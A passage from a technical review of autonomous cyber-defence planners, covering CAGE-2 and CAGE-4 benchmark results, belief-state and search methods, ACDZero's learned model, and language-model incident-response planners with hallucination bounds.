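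The result for CARDIFF-PPO is clear, but the planners' figures are hard to interpret. Both scores and their standard deviations (0.18 and 2.00) are identical to those for the fixed layout with 30 seconds of search. New random episodes would be very unlikely to reproduce all four numbers to the last digit. Hammar and colleagues do not say that they ran the planners again, so the figures may have been carried over from the fixed-layout results.

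A planner can reasonably be expected to cope with a new layout if its simulator includes the change, because it can simulate the new network, whereas a policy trained on a single layout cannot. The comparison does not show how well CARDIFF-PPO would have done if it had trained on many layouts.

### A trained policy with a belief state

C-POMCP searches and keeps a belief state, while CARDIFF-PPO does neither. Le and Stadler's defender, BF-PPO, keeps a belief state but does not search. Like CARDIFF-PPO, it is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that changes the policy in small steps to keep training stable.

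BF-PPO updates a particle filter at each step, draws one particle at random and gives it to the policy as if it were the true state of the network. Le and Stadler chose this shortcut because their model has about 10³⁹ states, so a full list of probabilities would be far too large an input for a neural network. If 47% of the particles mark a machine as compromised, the policy has a 47% chance of receiving a state in which it is compromised, but never receives the probability itself. BF-PPO also needs a simulator during operation to move the filter's particles forward.

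Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker. Each training run lasted 40,000 episodes of 100 steps, and they used four random seeds. The table compares their results with CARDIFF-PPO's scores on the public leaderboard and C-POMCP's scores after 15 seconds of search.

| Attacker | Steps | CARDIFF-PPO | BF-PPO | C-POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | −3.41 | −3.42 | −3.37 |
| Direct | 50 | −6.41 | −6.24 | −6.57 |
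| Direct | 100 | −13.76 | −12.82 | −12.98 |
| Exploring | 30 | −5.64 | −4.22 | −5.66 |
| Exploring | 50 | −8.69 | −6.92 | −8.57 |
| Exploring | 100 | −16.60 | −11.56 | −15.87 |

All three perform almost equally well against the direct attacker. BF-PPO leads CARDIFF-PPO by 0.94 points at 100 steps. If both means come from 100 episodes, as Le and Stadler state, that lead is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Against the exploring attacker, BF-PPO's lead is 5.04 points, almost nine times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

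BF-PPO had an advantage because its policy and particle filter were specific to one known attacker, while a leaderboard entry has to face all the attackers. Le and Stadler do not compare BF-PPO with C-POMCP, on the grounds that it plans online and is a different type of method. The C-POMCP column comes from separate experiments by Hammar and colleagues, but a rough comparison is reasonable because CARDIFF-PPO scored about the same in both papers. On that basis, a defender can reach the best known scores on CAGE-2 without searching.

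### Belief aggregation with rollout

Hammar, Li and colleagues designed a planner that does part of its work in advance. Its first component, belief aggregation, shrinks the problem enough for a computer to solve it. *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Li, Hammar and Bertsekas, 2025) explains the idea with a treasure hunt. If each of 20 sites may or may not hold a treasure, there are over a million combinations. A searcher who tracks only the most valuable site that still holds one has just 21 possibilities to consider, which the paper calls "feature states".

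The method then replaces the infinite range of possible beliefs with a finite set of representative ones. At a resolution of 2, every probability has to be 0, ½ or 1, which gives 32,896 representative beliefs for 256 feature states. The planner computes the best action and expected future cost for each of them by dynamic programming, which works out the cost of each belief from the costs of those that can follow it. The resulting base policy maps any belief to the action for the nearest representative belief.

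Hammar, Li and colleagues count more than 10⁴⁷ states in CAGE-2. They reduced these to about 427,500 feature states, which record the attacker's location, its target and the arrangement of decoys. They set the resolution to 1, so each representative belief assigns all probability to a single feature state. In effect, the base policy acts as if the most probable feature state were the true one. Computing this policy took 8.5 minutes.

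The second component corrects the base policy during operation. Before each real action, the planner tries every option for the next one or two steps, rather than growing a tree with the upper-confidence rule. It then follows the base policy in simulation for up to 20 more steps and uses the precomputed costs for everything after that.

In theory, this correction never makes the base policy worse if the planner evaluates that policy exactly. Errors in the evaluation weaken this guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one step of lookahead, the final policy may fall short of the optimum by up to 198 times the error in the estimated costs.

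### Separating the belief from the search

The same experiments give the best available evidence on whether the belief state or the search matters more. Hammar, Li and colleagues ran several defenders with and without a particle filter against the direct attacker over 100 steps. They then repeated the test with a network that changes at step 20, when decoys stop fooling the attacker. The table shows the defenders' penalties as negative scores.

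| Defender | Belief state | Search | Standard network | Decoys fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF-PPO | No | No | −13.69 | −57.45 |
| CARDIFF-PPO | Yes | No | −13.31 | −56.45 |
| Plain PPO | No | No | −280 | −341 |
| Plain PPO | Yes | No | −119 | −326 |
| Base policy from aggregation | Yes | No | −15.19 | −61.72 |
| Base policy with rollout | Yes | 14.8 s | −13.23 | −37.89 |
| POMCP | Yes | 30 s | −29.51 | −53.18 |
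| C-POMCP | Yes | 30 s | −13.32 | −38.71 |

On the standard network, the belief state improved CARDIFF-PPO by only 0.38 points, less than the variation between runs. One reason may be that CARDIFF-PPO's input already summarises past events. According to Hammar and colleagues, it includes which machines the attacker has scanned and which decoys are running. Plain PPO gained much more from the belief state but remained a poor defender.

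It is hard to credit the belief state for all of BF-PPO's success, because plain PPO with a particle filter scored −119 and BF-PPO scored −12.82, although both combine PPO with a belief state. The training or the way the policy receives the belief must account for much of the difference. Hammar, Li and colleagues used only the direct attacker, so their results cannot explain BF-PPO's large lead against the exploring attacker.

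Search improved the base policy by about 2 points on the standard network. Almost all of that gain came from looking one step ahead with the precomputed costs, which took 0.01 seconds and scored −13.32. But search and a belief state are not enough, since POMCP has both and scored −29.51. The successful planners also focused the search, either by pruning actions or by starting from a good base policy.

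The table doesn't include C-POMCP without its belief state, so we can't tell exactly how much of that planner's score comes from the belief state and how much from search. The table also isn't an independent check of C-POMCP, because its standard-network scores for C-POMCP and POMCP match those in the 2024 paper at every search time. Yet Hammar, Li and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 1,000 evaluations, while the earlier paper describes three random seeds. The new table also lists a random base policy for both planners, but the earlier paper specifies one that does nothing.

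Search helped far more when the decoys failed. It improved the base policy by almost 24 points, while the belief state improved CARDIFF-PPO by only 1. POMCP also overtook CARDIFF-PPO, despite scoring less than half as well on the standard network. A longer search became worthwhile too. Looking two steps ahead and then running a 20-step rollout scored −37.89, compared with −58.23 for looking one step ahead without rollouts. The precomputed costs assumed that decoys worked, so the planner had to simulate further ahead to account for their failure.

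This advantage depends on somebody updating the simulator when the network changes. With an updated simulator, the rollout planner adapted in about 15 seconds, whereas Hammar, Li and colleagues found that policies trained by deep reinforcement learning needed minutes or hours of further optimisation.

### A test on physical servers

Hammar, Li and colleagues also tested their planner outside CAGE-2, on eight virtual machines running on three physical servers. They could not compare it with C-POMCP there, because C-POMCP was designed specifically for CAGE-2. The task was simpler than CAGE-2. Every 30 seconds, the defender chose which machines to restore, based on the number of alerts from each. The defender lost points for leaving a compromised machine alone and for restoring a healthy one.

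To build the planner's model, the researchers recorded alerts over 24,386 time steps of attacks and responses, or about 200 hours. They then compared the planner with a policy trained using PPO, a fixed schedule that restored the machines every fifth step, and the planner's own base policy.

| Defender | Stable system | After a change in background activity |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy with rollout | −20.12 | −20.92 |
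| Base policy alone | −106.00 | −114.48 |
| PPO | −19.71 | −49.71 |
| Fixed schedule | −168.09 | −168.09 |

On the stable system, search cut the base policy's losses by four-fifths, but PPO did equally well without it. PPO was less consistent, with a standard deviation of 9.32 over five evaluations compared with 0.45 for the planner. Hammar, Li and colleagues often had to restart PPO's training with different random seeds to get a good policy.

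The planner kept its advantage when new background processes changed the pattern of alerts. It adapted in 19 seconds, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes on the same hardware. The planner's best setting took 19.3 seconds per decision, which fits within the testbed's 30-second steps.

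## How can a defender learn to plan with a model it has trained?

C-POMCP and the rollout planner both need a hand-written simulator, and at their best settings they take seconds per decision. ACDZero, the defender that Li and colleagues built for CAGE-4, learns a model of the network during training and searches inside that model. A fast policy learns to imitate the search, and after training it defends the network without searching.

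### The network as a graph

A neural network that reads a fixed list of numbers learns what each position in the list means. If the same machines appear in a different order, the input looks new even though the situation hasn't changed. This is a serious problem in CAGE-4, where the number of machines varies between episodes. ACDZero therefore turns each defender's observation into a graph with four kinds of node:

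- hosts, with their operating system and role;
- subnets, which also carry the 8-bit messages from other defenders;
- ports, with their number, type of service and a flag for decoys;
- files that the defender has analysed, with their density and signature status.

A separate list of numbers holds facts about the whole network, such as the mission phase.

A graph neural network, the encoder, then summarises the graph by computing a list of numbers (an embedding) for each node, using information from the nodes connected to it. ACDZero first combines the ports and files on each host, then the hosts in each subnet. The result doesn't depend on the order of the hosts, and the same encoder works for five hosts or fifteen.

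Actions also apply to parts of the graph. Analyse, Restore and DeployDecoy each target a host node, while BlockTraffic and its opposite, AllowTraffic, change the link between two subnets.

### A model without the rules

The search follows the design of MuZero, a game-playing program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go without using the rules to look ahead. It learned to predict only what its search needed. ACDZero has the same components:

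- The representation network is the graph encoder. It turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state.
- The reward network predicts the reward for that step.
- The prediction network gives each action a prior probability and estimates the value of the hidden state, meaning the total reward that will follow.

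The value estimate replaces the rollout, and a hidden state whose numbers have no predefined meaning replaces POMCP's particles.

Unlike POMCP, ACDZero gives each action only one next state in the tree, with no separate branches for different observations. Its search therefore has to plan the same actions after Analyse, whatever Analyse finds. The value network can still learn that Analyse tends to be useful, because it trains on the rewards that follow it.

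### Sixteen simulations per action

Each defender runs 16 simulations before it acts in training. That is too few for ordinary UCT, which tries every action once before comparing them. A zone with ten hosts already offers 30 ways to use Analyse, Restore and DeployDecoy. ACDZero instead selects the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c₁ × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the action's mean value so far, P is its prior probability, N(s, a) is its number of visits, and the sum is the total number of visits to all actions in that state. The constant c₁ is about 1.25. After nine simulations, an action with a prior of 0.5 and four visits has a bonus of 0.38. An untried action with a prior of 0.01 has a bonus of only 0.04, so the search will probably never try it.

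This saves time when the prior is good, but the search can miss a useful action if the network gives it too low a prior. ACDZero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root during training, with a weight of 25%.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics network produces a new hidden state and the prediction network estimates its value. Backup then adds this value to the rewards predicted along the path, with a discount factor of 0.99. After the last simulation, the search converts the visit counts into recommended probabilities for the actions. If three actions received 8, 6 and 2 visits, their probabilities are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%.

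### What the joint loss teaches

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. ACDZero adds three of them:

L = L(PPO) + 0.5 × L(distill) + 0.5 × L(value)

The first term teaches the policy from the rewards it actually received:

L(PPO) = −E[min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)]

Here E denotes an average over the training data, and r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. If the old policy chose a successful Restore 20% of the time, one update gives no extra credit for raising that above 24%. (Li and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, although PPO maximises this quantity.)

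The distillation term teaches the policy to agree with the search:

L(distill) = E[Σ π(search) × ln(π(search) / π(policy))]

The sum runs over the available actions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows when the policy gives a low probability to an action that the search gives a high one. The policy therefore learns from several possible futures that the search compared, as well as from the one that happened.

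The value term trains the model used for the search. ACDZero runs the model forward for several steps along a recorded sequence of actions, then compares the predicted rewards and values with the recorded outcomes. It does not train the model to reproduce the alerts. The hidden state therefore keeps information that helps to predict rewards, such as whether a host is compromised, and can omit the rest.

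### Why the deployed agent does not search

After training, the policy needs only one pass through a neural network to choose an action, which helps it meet CAGE-4's time limit of about 0.2 seconds per step.

In the CAGE-2 tests, search helped most when decoys stopped working and someone updated the simulator. ACDZero's final policy is less flexible because it can't use an updated model in that way and would need more training. Li and colleagues didn't test this kind of change.

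The ACDZero paper states that its agent runs without search at inference, but the evaluation settings include a "temperature", which in the paper's method sharpens the probabilities derived from search visits. Some of the reported scores may therefore not come from the policy alone.

### Results on CAGE-4

Li and colleagues tested ACDZero over 100 episodes of 500 steps against the standard attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent. They compared it with KEEP, the graph-based defender from *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* by King, Bowman and Huang (2025). The other two baselines, PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN), read the observation as a fixed list. A DQN learns to estimate the total reward that follows each action.

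| Defender | Score | Clean hosts | Recovery precision | Steps to recover | Successful attacks on services per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDZero | −150.03 | 82% | 71% | 46.2 | 1.28 |
| KEEP | −193.68 | 74% | 61% | 58.7 | 2.45 |
| PPO | −597.28 | 21% | 14% | 138.6 | 9.51 |
| DQN | −606.20 | 19% | 12% | 142.3 | 9.84 |

Recovery precision is the share of recovery actions that dealt with a real compromise. Almost three in ten of ACDZero's recovery actions did not, and it took an average of 46 steps, nearly a tenth of an episode, to recover a machine. It still did better than KEEP on every measure.

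Most of the progress over PPO came before ACDZero. KEEP scored about 404 points better than PPO, and ACDZero improved on KEEP by another 44. H-MARL Expert, which does not use tree search, has a better published score than ACDZero (−129.53), although scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable.

Li and colleagues report a 29.2% improvement over KEEP. KEEP's loss is 193.68 and ACDZero's is 150.03, a difference of 43.65 points. That is 22.5% of KEEP's loss, which is the usual way to express an improvement over a baseline, and 29.1% of ACDZero's loss, which is close to the reported figure.

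### How much did the search contribute?

Li and colleagues also removed parts of ACDZero one at a time:

| Version | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −150.03 | 19.85 |
| Fixed exploration constant | −158.91 | 21.33 |
| No noise at the root | −162.45 | 20.72 |
| No distillation | −175.23 | 23.41 |
| No MCTS | −193.68 | 21.07 |

The last row, which should be the best evidence for search, has exactly the same score and standard deviation as KEEP. Two separately trained defenders would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so Li and colleagues probably used KEEP's result instead of training ACDZero again without search. If so, the 44-point gap also includes the effects of any other differences between the two defenders, such as their network designs.

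Fixing the exploration constant at 1.25 lowered ACDZero's score by 9 points, which is also puzzling. ACDZero's settings match those of MuZero, in which c₁ equals 1.25 + ln((n + 19,653) / 19,652) after n simulations. With 16 simulations, c₁ rises only to 1.2509. If ACDZero uses the same formula, fixing the constant changes it by less than 0.1%, which can hardly explain the loss. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues don't report how many runs each score is based on, so the 12-point effect of the noise may also be due to chance. The 25-point effect of distillation is larger, and is better evidence that imitating the search helps.

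Training ACDZero takes 2.5 times as much computation per step as training KEEP. ACDZero's score levelled off after about 30,000 episodes and KEEP's after 40,000, so ACDZero used nearly twice as much computation to reach that stage. Li and colleagues call the total training time comparable. That would be true of the time needed to match KEEP's final score of −193.68 only if ACDZero reached that score within about 16,000 episodes.

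### Learning from less interaction

Thirty thousand episodes contain 15 million steps, which would take almost six months to collect from a real network at one step per second. ACDZero can search without a simulator but still needs one for training. Li and colleagues suggest training the model on records from existing defenders to reduce this need.

Other researchers use learned models mainly to get more training out of each interaction. *CyberWorld* (2026) applies a design called Dreamer, in which a policy is trained on futures predicted by a learned model. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) repeatedly collects episodes on a testbed, fits the model to them and trains the policy on predicted futures.

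FOE-Dreamer splits its hidden state into three parts. The first tracks what the defender can change, such as isolated hosts and decoys. The second is meant to capture background activity by users and routine maintenance, and the third summarises the attacker's recent behaviour. The policy receives only the first and third parts, while the reward predictor receives all three.

### Planning with a language model

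A large language model contains a great deal of written knowledge about attacks and repairs. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, used one to propose responses and predict their outcomes, so their planner needs no simulator. It advises staff on how to recover after an attack and can recommend any action that can be described in text, such as wiping a particular server.

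The planner tracks recovery with six yes-or-no entries. They record whether the responders have contained the attack, assessed its scope, preserved evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored services. To choose an action, the planner works as follows:

1. It extracts details such as vulnerability identifiers from the logs and looks up current information about them.
2. The language model proposes three actions.
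3. For each action, the model predicts the new recovery state. It then continues to propose actions and predict their effects until all six entries are "yes". The planner uses three such simulations per action.
4. The planner selects the action with the shortest average recovery, updates the state and repeats the process.

These are rollouts without a search tree, and the language model supplies every step of them.

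The researchers used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on their own hardware. They attacked a testbed and wrote 500 training examples from the logs. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, then generated similar examples for other systems and attacks, bringing the total to 68,000. More than 99% of the training data is therefore synthetic.

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. They measured recovery time as the number of actions, counting an action twice if it included unnecessary steps.

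| Planner | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 13.46 | 3.00% |
| Without looking up information | 14.68 | 4.13% |
| Without lookahead | 20.87 | 7.75% |
| Without training on incidents | 25.68 | 12.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.48% |
| o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% |

The complete planner's recovery time was 17% shorter than Gemini's and 22% shorter than o3's, though o3 was slightly faster on one of the four datasets. Without lookahead, the small model did worse than all three larger ones. The comparison doesn't show what a larger model could do with the same lookahead.

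In a separate test on CAGE-2 without decoys, the planner and PPO had similar recovery times. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident, while the planner needed none. This test did not use the official CAGE-2 score, so its results can't be compared with C-POMCP's.

The main experiments are also limited because they use recorded logs, which can't change in response to an action. The researchers therefore had to judge the proposals against response plans they had written themselves.

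### The bound on invented actions

Language models sometimes propose actions that sound plausible but are useless, such as patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected recovery time unchanged. Their proof treats every other action as helpful, so it doesn't cover actions that lengthen recovery.

They prove that the planner will avoid a hallucinated action if at least one of its candidates is useful, it runs enough simulations, and

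δ > 2η × J × (J̃ + 1)

δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time that a useful action can bring. The error η is the largest total difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next recovery state. J and J̃ are the longest expected recovery times in reality and in the model, respectively. If δ is 1 and both recovery times are 10, η must be below 0.0045.

This condition is hard to meet. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) reports that a model of the same size, trained on 50,000 examples from the same dataset, predicted the full recovery state correctly in 98% of test cases. If each true outcome is certain, a 2% error rate corresponds to an η of about 0.04, which is about nine times the limit in this example.

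Even a perfect comparison fails if every candidate is hallucinated. If each candidate has an independent probability h of being hallucinated, the chance that all N are is hᴺ. The researchers estimate h from L test actions and use a standard inequality to limit the error of the estimate:

P(true h ≥ estimated h + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²L)

With 30 test actions and 99% confidence, ε is 0.28. If three of the 30 actions are hallucinated, the upper limit for h is about 38%. The chance that three candidates are all hallucinated is then at most about 5%, and with ten candidates it is less than 0.01%.

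But mistakes by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If it misinterprets an incident, it may propose ten useless actions as easily as three. In the experiments, the hallucination rate fell roughly linearly as the researchers added candidate actions, while the bound fell exponentially. They take this as a sign that the conditions of the first proof did not fully hold, and they recommend that a person check the actions in most cases.

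### Abstaining when predictions disagree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, gave the planner a way to reject all its candidates. They also extended the definition of hallucination to actions that delay recovery. The new planner compares the recovery times Tᵢ that the model predicts after each of its N candidates:

consistency = exp(−β × Σ(Tᵢ − mean)² / N)

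With three candidates and β = 0.9, predictions of 5, 5 and 6 steps give a consistency of 0.82. The planner requires more than 0.9, so it abstains. It then gets feedback on its preferred action, for example from an expert or a test on a copy of the network. It adds this feedback to the prompt and generates new candidates.

The researchers set the threshold using 100 cases in which the preferred action was known to be hallucinated. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, its chance of passing the check is at most 5%. Unlike the earlier bound, this one doesn't require accurate predictions. However, it covers only a single check, so if the model makes hallucinated proposals three rounds in a row, the chance that at least one passes could reach 15%.

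Average recovery time fell to 12.02, and abstaining reduced the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The feedback explained why an action would or wouldn't work. Hammar and colleagues don't describe giving the larger models the same help, so the comparison may favour the planner.

### Checking predictions against the network

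Gao, Hammar and Li's planner also predicts the alerts that should follow each action. If the real alerts differ, it uses a larger model, GPT-5.2, to revise its guess about the attacker's tactics. The researchers report recovery up to 23% faster than with larger models alone. Revising the guess helped only modestly, perhaps because most test incidents needed only about five actions. The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to judge whether the actions were effective, so the result depends on the same model that helped to plan them.

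Planning five actions took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or about four minutes per action, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for C-POMCP on CAGE-2.

In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) built a digital twin, a working copy of a network with five servers. A rollout planner decides which server to recover first, using a simplified model of how the attack could spread through the twin. A language model then writes the commands, and the planner runs them in the twin and rejects any that fail.

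Across three attacks, with 50 runs per method, this planner recovered the network about 90% of the time. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each recovered it less than 75% of the time, even though the researchers gave them the planner's order of recovery. The planner's commands took 15.1% less time to run on average, but that figure excludes the time spent planning, generating text and testing commands.

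Gao and colleagues credit the higher recovery rate to the tests in the digital twin. They also used the twin to score every method, so the planner could try out its commands in the same environment used to evaluate them. A command that works in the twin may still fail on a real network if the two differ.

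## What happens when the planner's model is wrong or its search is too short?

A planner chooses the action that does best in its model, so even a thorough search can lead to a bad decision if the model is wrong. Even with a good model, it can lose track of the attacker or stop searching before it finds the danger.

### Where the model comes from

Hammar and colleagues based C-POMCP's model on the source code of CAGE-2. They even copied a rule they found unintuitive, that an attacker that escalates to root on a machine discovers the machines that use that machine's service. They also aimed to make the model detailed enough that an optimal strategy in it would score well on the benchmark. C-POMCP's scores therefore show what it can do with a model fitted to the test, and nobody will have a model fitted that way to a company's network.

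On a real network, experts usually have to describe the possible attacks. Many security teams already do this with attack trees, which have the attacker's goal at the top, the entry points at the bottom and the steps between them. An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures to some of the steps. *From attack trees to timed stochastic games* (Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a tree only matches responses to attacks and doesn't plan ahead.

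In an example adapted from the paper, an attacker can reach a server by three routes. Blocking one route costs 1 unit, and blocking the point where all three meet costs 2. The tree recommends blocking whichever route the attacker is using. If the attacker tries another route with probability p after each block, blocking the routes one by one costs 1 + p + p² on average. When p is above about 62%, blocking the meeting point at the start is cheaper on average.

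A Markov decision process can capture this, but Caiazzi and colleagues call the modelling "difficult and error-prone", even for experienced users. Their program, Panacea, converts an attack-defence tree with costs and durations into a game between attacker and defender that an existing solver can solve.

The designer still has to decide how much detail to include. Panacea's game has a true-or-false entry for each attack and defence action in the tree, so 12 actions give 4,096 possible states and 30 give over a billion. Caiazzi and colleagues found that changing the duration of a single action can completely change the best strategies for both sides, so even a small error can matter. With Panacea, the expert doesn't have to do the mathematics, but any attack the expert leaves out of the tree will also be missing from the game.

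Designers can also measure how a network behaves. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, built a digital twin of a network with 64 servers, attacked it and recorded about 100,000 measurements of alert activity. Each measurement could take any of 26,178 values, so each value had fewer than four measurements on average. A model built directly from these counts assigns zero probability to any value that did not occur during recording, even though that value may occur later.

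ACDZero needs neither an expert nor a separate set of measurements, because it learns its model during training.

### What observation alone cannot show

More data does not always correct a wrong model. Hammar and colleagues prove that observations alone cannot reveal the effects of defensive actions in CAGE-2 by giving two models that produce the same observations but different results when the defender acts.

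The example has one machine and one decision. In both models, the attacker always gains root and the service always stays up. The first model gives a score of 1 if the attacker has root, the second gives 1 if the service is up, and both give 0 otherwise. A sensible designer would not reward root access, but the proof only needs the two models to differ. While the defender does nothing, the observations are the same in both models and the score is always 1. If the defender evicts the attacker, the score falls to 0 in the first model and stays at 1 in the second, and nothing recorded before the eviction shows which will happen.

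This example is somewhat artificial, because a defender normally knows its own scoring rule. But the same problem can arise with an attacker's behaviour. Suppose an intruder has controlled a server for a month. Restoring the server might end the intrusion, but an intruder who has stolen a password would be back within minutes, and the month's logs could be identical in both cases.

Logs of past responses can mislead, because staff tend to choose stronger responses for worse intrusions, which can make the stronger responses look harmful. The defender therefore has to know the model or run controlled experiments. Hammar and colleagues note that experiments are costly and often not feasible on a system in use, and that nearly all existing methods for autonomous cyber defence assume access to a simulator. A digital twin allows controlled experiments, but the results apply to the real network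 only if the two behave alike.

### A wrong model of the attacker

In 2017, security researchers at first mistook the NotPetya malware for a version of Petya, a known type of ransomware. Many organisations responded as they would to ransomware, but NotPetya was designed to be destructive. Hammar and colleagues use this case to show how a wrong model of an attacker can delay an effective response.

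A planner could make a similar mistake. Suppose its simulator contains only an attacker that heads straight for the operational server, but the real attacker stays in the office subnet and copies files. The planner would place decoys on the route to the server. It would tend to dismiss repeated alerts from the office subnet as noise, because its simulated attacker never stays there.

Hammar and colleagues found some direct evidence of this problem in cyber defence by simulating a defender that had to guess how many steps ahead the attacker was planning. The further the guess was from the truth, the worse the defender performed. It also performed worse when it misjudged the number of legitimate clients, which affects how many alerts are normal.

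### When no particle matches the network

A particle filter can miss unlikely states from the start, and it can also lose one that it already holds, even if the simulator is correct. Suppose only one of C-POMCP's 1,000 particles marks a machine as compromised, and new alerts neither support nor contradict it. At each step, the filter draws 1,000 new particles at random from the old ones. The chance that it never draws this particle in one step is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. After ten steps, the chance that no copy remains is about 84%. An intruder who enters by an unlikely route and then stays quiet could therefore disappear from the belief state.

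The defender would then attribute any alerts to clients or to an attack elsewhere. C-POMCP could still choose to analyse the machine, but its search would estimate no benefit from doing so, because Analyse finds nothing in any of the simulations.

If the defender analysed the machine anyway and found the intruder, no particle would match the result. C-POMCP would have no suitable particle to resample, and POMCP would keep drawing particles without ever finding a match. A working defender needs a backup procedure for this case, such as adding randomly altered particles, as Silver and Veness did.

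When Hammar and colleagues compared C-POMCP with other defenders, they varied the search time rather than the number of particles, so their results do not show how often a set of 1,000 particles fails on CAGE-2.

### A learned model outside its training data

A learned model trains on many examples of the actions its training policy favours and few of the others. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how this affects MuZero, whose design ACDZero follows. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

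Predictions over short sequences were almost perfect, but the errors grew with sequence length, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. He et al. also tested every possible eight-action sequence in the pole task and every four-action sequence in the other two. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

These errors limited what search could achieve. In one experiment, the researchers tested the learned model on its own. They removed the policy's guidance by giving every action the same prior probability, and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. The search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than a search with the true rules.

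When the policy guided the search again, the search did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues found that this guidance kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

If a policy almost never restores a headquarters server during a mission, a learned model would be trained on few examples of what follows, and might wrongly predict a quick recovery or a long outage. ACDZero's strong preference for familiar actions should reduce such errors, but could also prevent it from finding an unusual response that a new attack requires. Its final policy is meant to run without search, so a bad prediction would harm the policy during training, by giving it a poor example to imitate.

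This is an inference from games and control tasks. He et al. used tasks with no randomness or hidden information, and they caution that their conclusions may not apply to methods trained with additional losses. CAGE-4 has both randomness and hidden information, which probably makes prediction harder.

### Damage that few simulations reach

A search trap is an option that looks safe in most simulations but leads to severe damage in a few. In chess, for example, a move may work against almost every reply and lose to one.

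Suppose the defender loses 1 point by choosing Restore. Waiting loses nothing in 499 simulations out of 500, but in the other one the attacker destroys the backups and the defender loses 2,000 points. Waiting therefore loses 4 points on average, so the defender should restore. If the search simulates waiting 300 times, there is a 55% chance that it never encounters the attack and scores waiting as losing nothing. With 3,000 simulations, that chance falls to about 0.25%.

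A longer search helps only if the simulated attacker behaves like the real one. The simulated attacker might reach the backups once in 500 attempts, while a person who knows how to reach them may do so every time. The search can also miss damage that occurs too many steps ahead, especially when rollouts are as short as C-POMCP's four steps.

On CAGE-2, shortening the search reduced C-POMCP's score far more in long episodes than in short ones. When Hammar and colleagues cut the search from 15 seconds to 0.05 seconds, C-POMCP lost another 1.3 points against the direct attacker over 30 steps and another 12.1 over 100 steps. The extra loss was more than nine times as large in an episode 3.3 times as long. One possible reason is that the defender keeps losing points to an attack it fails to stop early. These averages don't show how much of the loss came from search traps and how much from ordinary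 errors in the estimated values.

### Revising the model during operation

A planner can also treat its model as uncertain and correct it as evidence arrives. Miehling and colleagues suggested tracking several models of the attacker at once. The first four papers in Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, assume a perfect model of the infrastructure. The fifth relaxes this assumption with a method called Conjectural Online Learning (COL).

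COL works on a much simpler problem than CAGE-2. The state is the number of compromised servers. At each step, the attacker either attacks or waits, and the defender either recovers all the servers or waits. The defender assigns a probability ρ(θ) to each candidate model θ and updates it after each observation o:

ρ′(θ) = P(o | θ, b) · ρ(θ) / Σ P(o | θ*, b) · ρ(θ*)

Here b is the belief state, and the sum covers all candidate models θ*. This is Bayes' rule again, but applied to the model instead of the state of the network.

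One experiment by Hammar and colleagues has two candidate models of alerts. In the first, a client triggers a high-priority alert 5% of the time and an attacker does so 30% of the time. In the second, the figures are 30% and 80%. Suppose the defender considers the models equally likely and thinks there is a 90% chance that the current traffic comes from a client. A high-priority alert then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075 under the first model and 0.35 under the second. If one arrives, the defender's probability for the second model rises from 50% to 82%.

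COL updates its estimate of how far ahead the attacker plans in the same way. At each step, it then does the following:

1. It draws one model and one planning distance for the attacker at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. It works out how such an attacker would behave.
3. It uses rollouts to choose its own action, as if the model it drew were correct.

### What the updates guarantee

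Hammar and colleagues prove that COL's probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidates that best fit the observations. They measure the misfit of a candidate as

K(θ) = E[ln(P(o | true model, b) / P(o | θ, b))]

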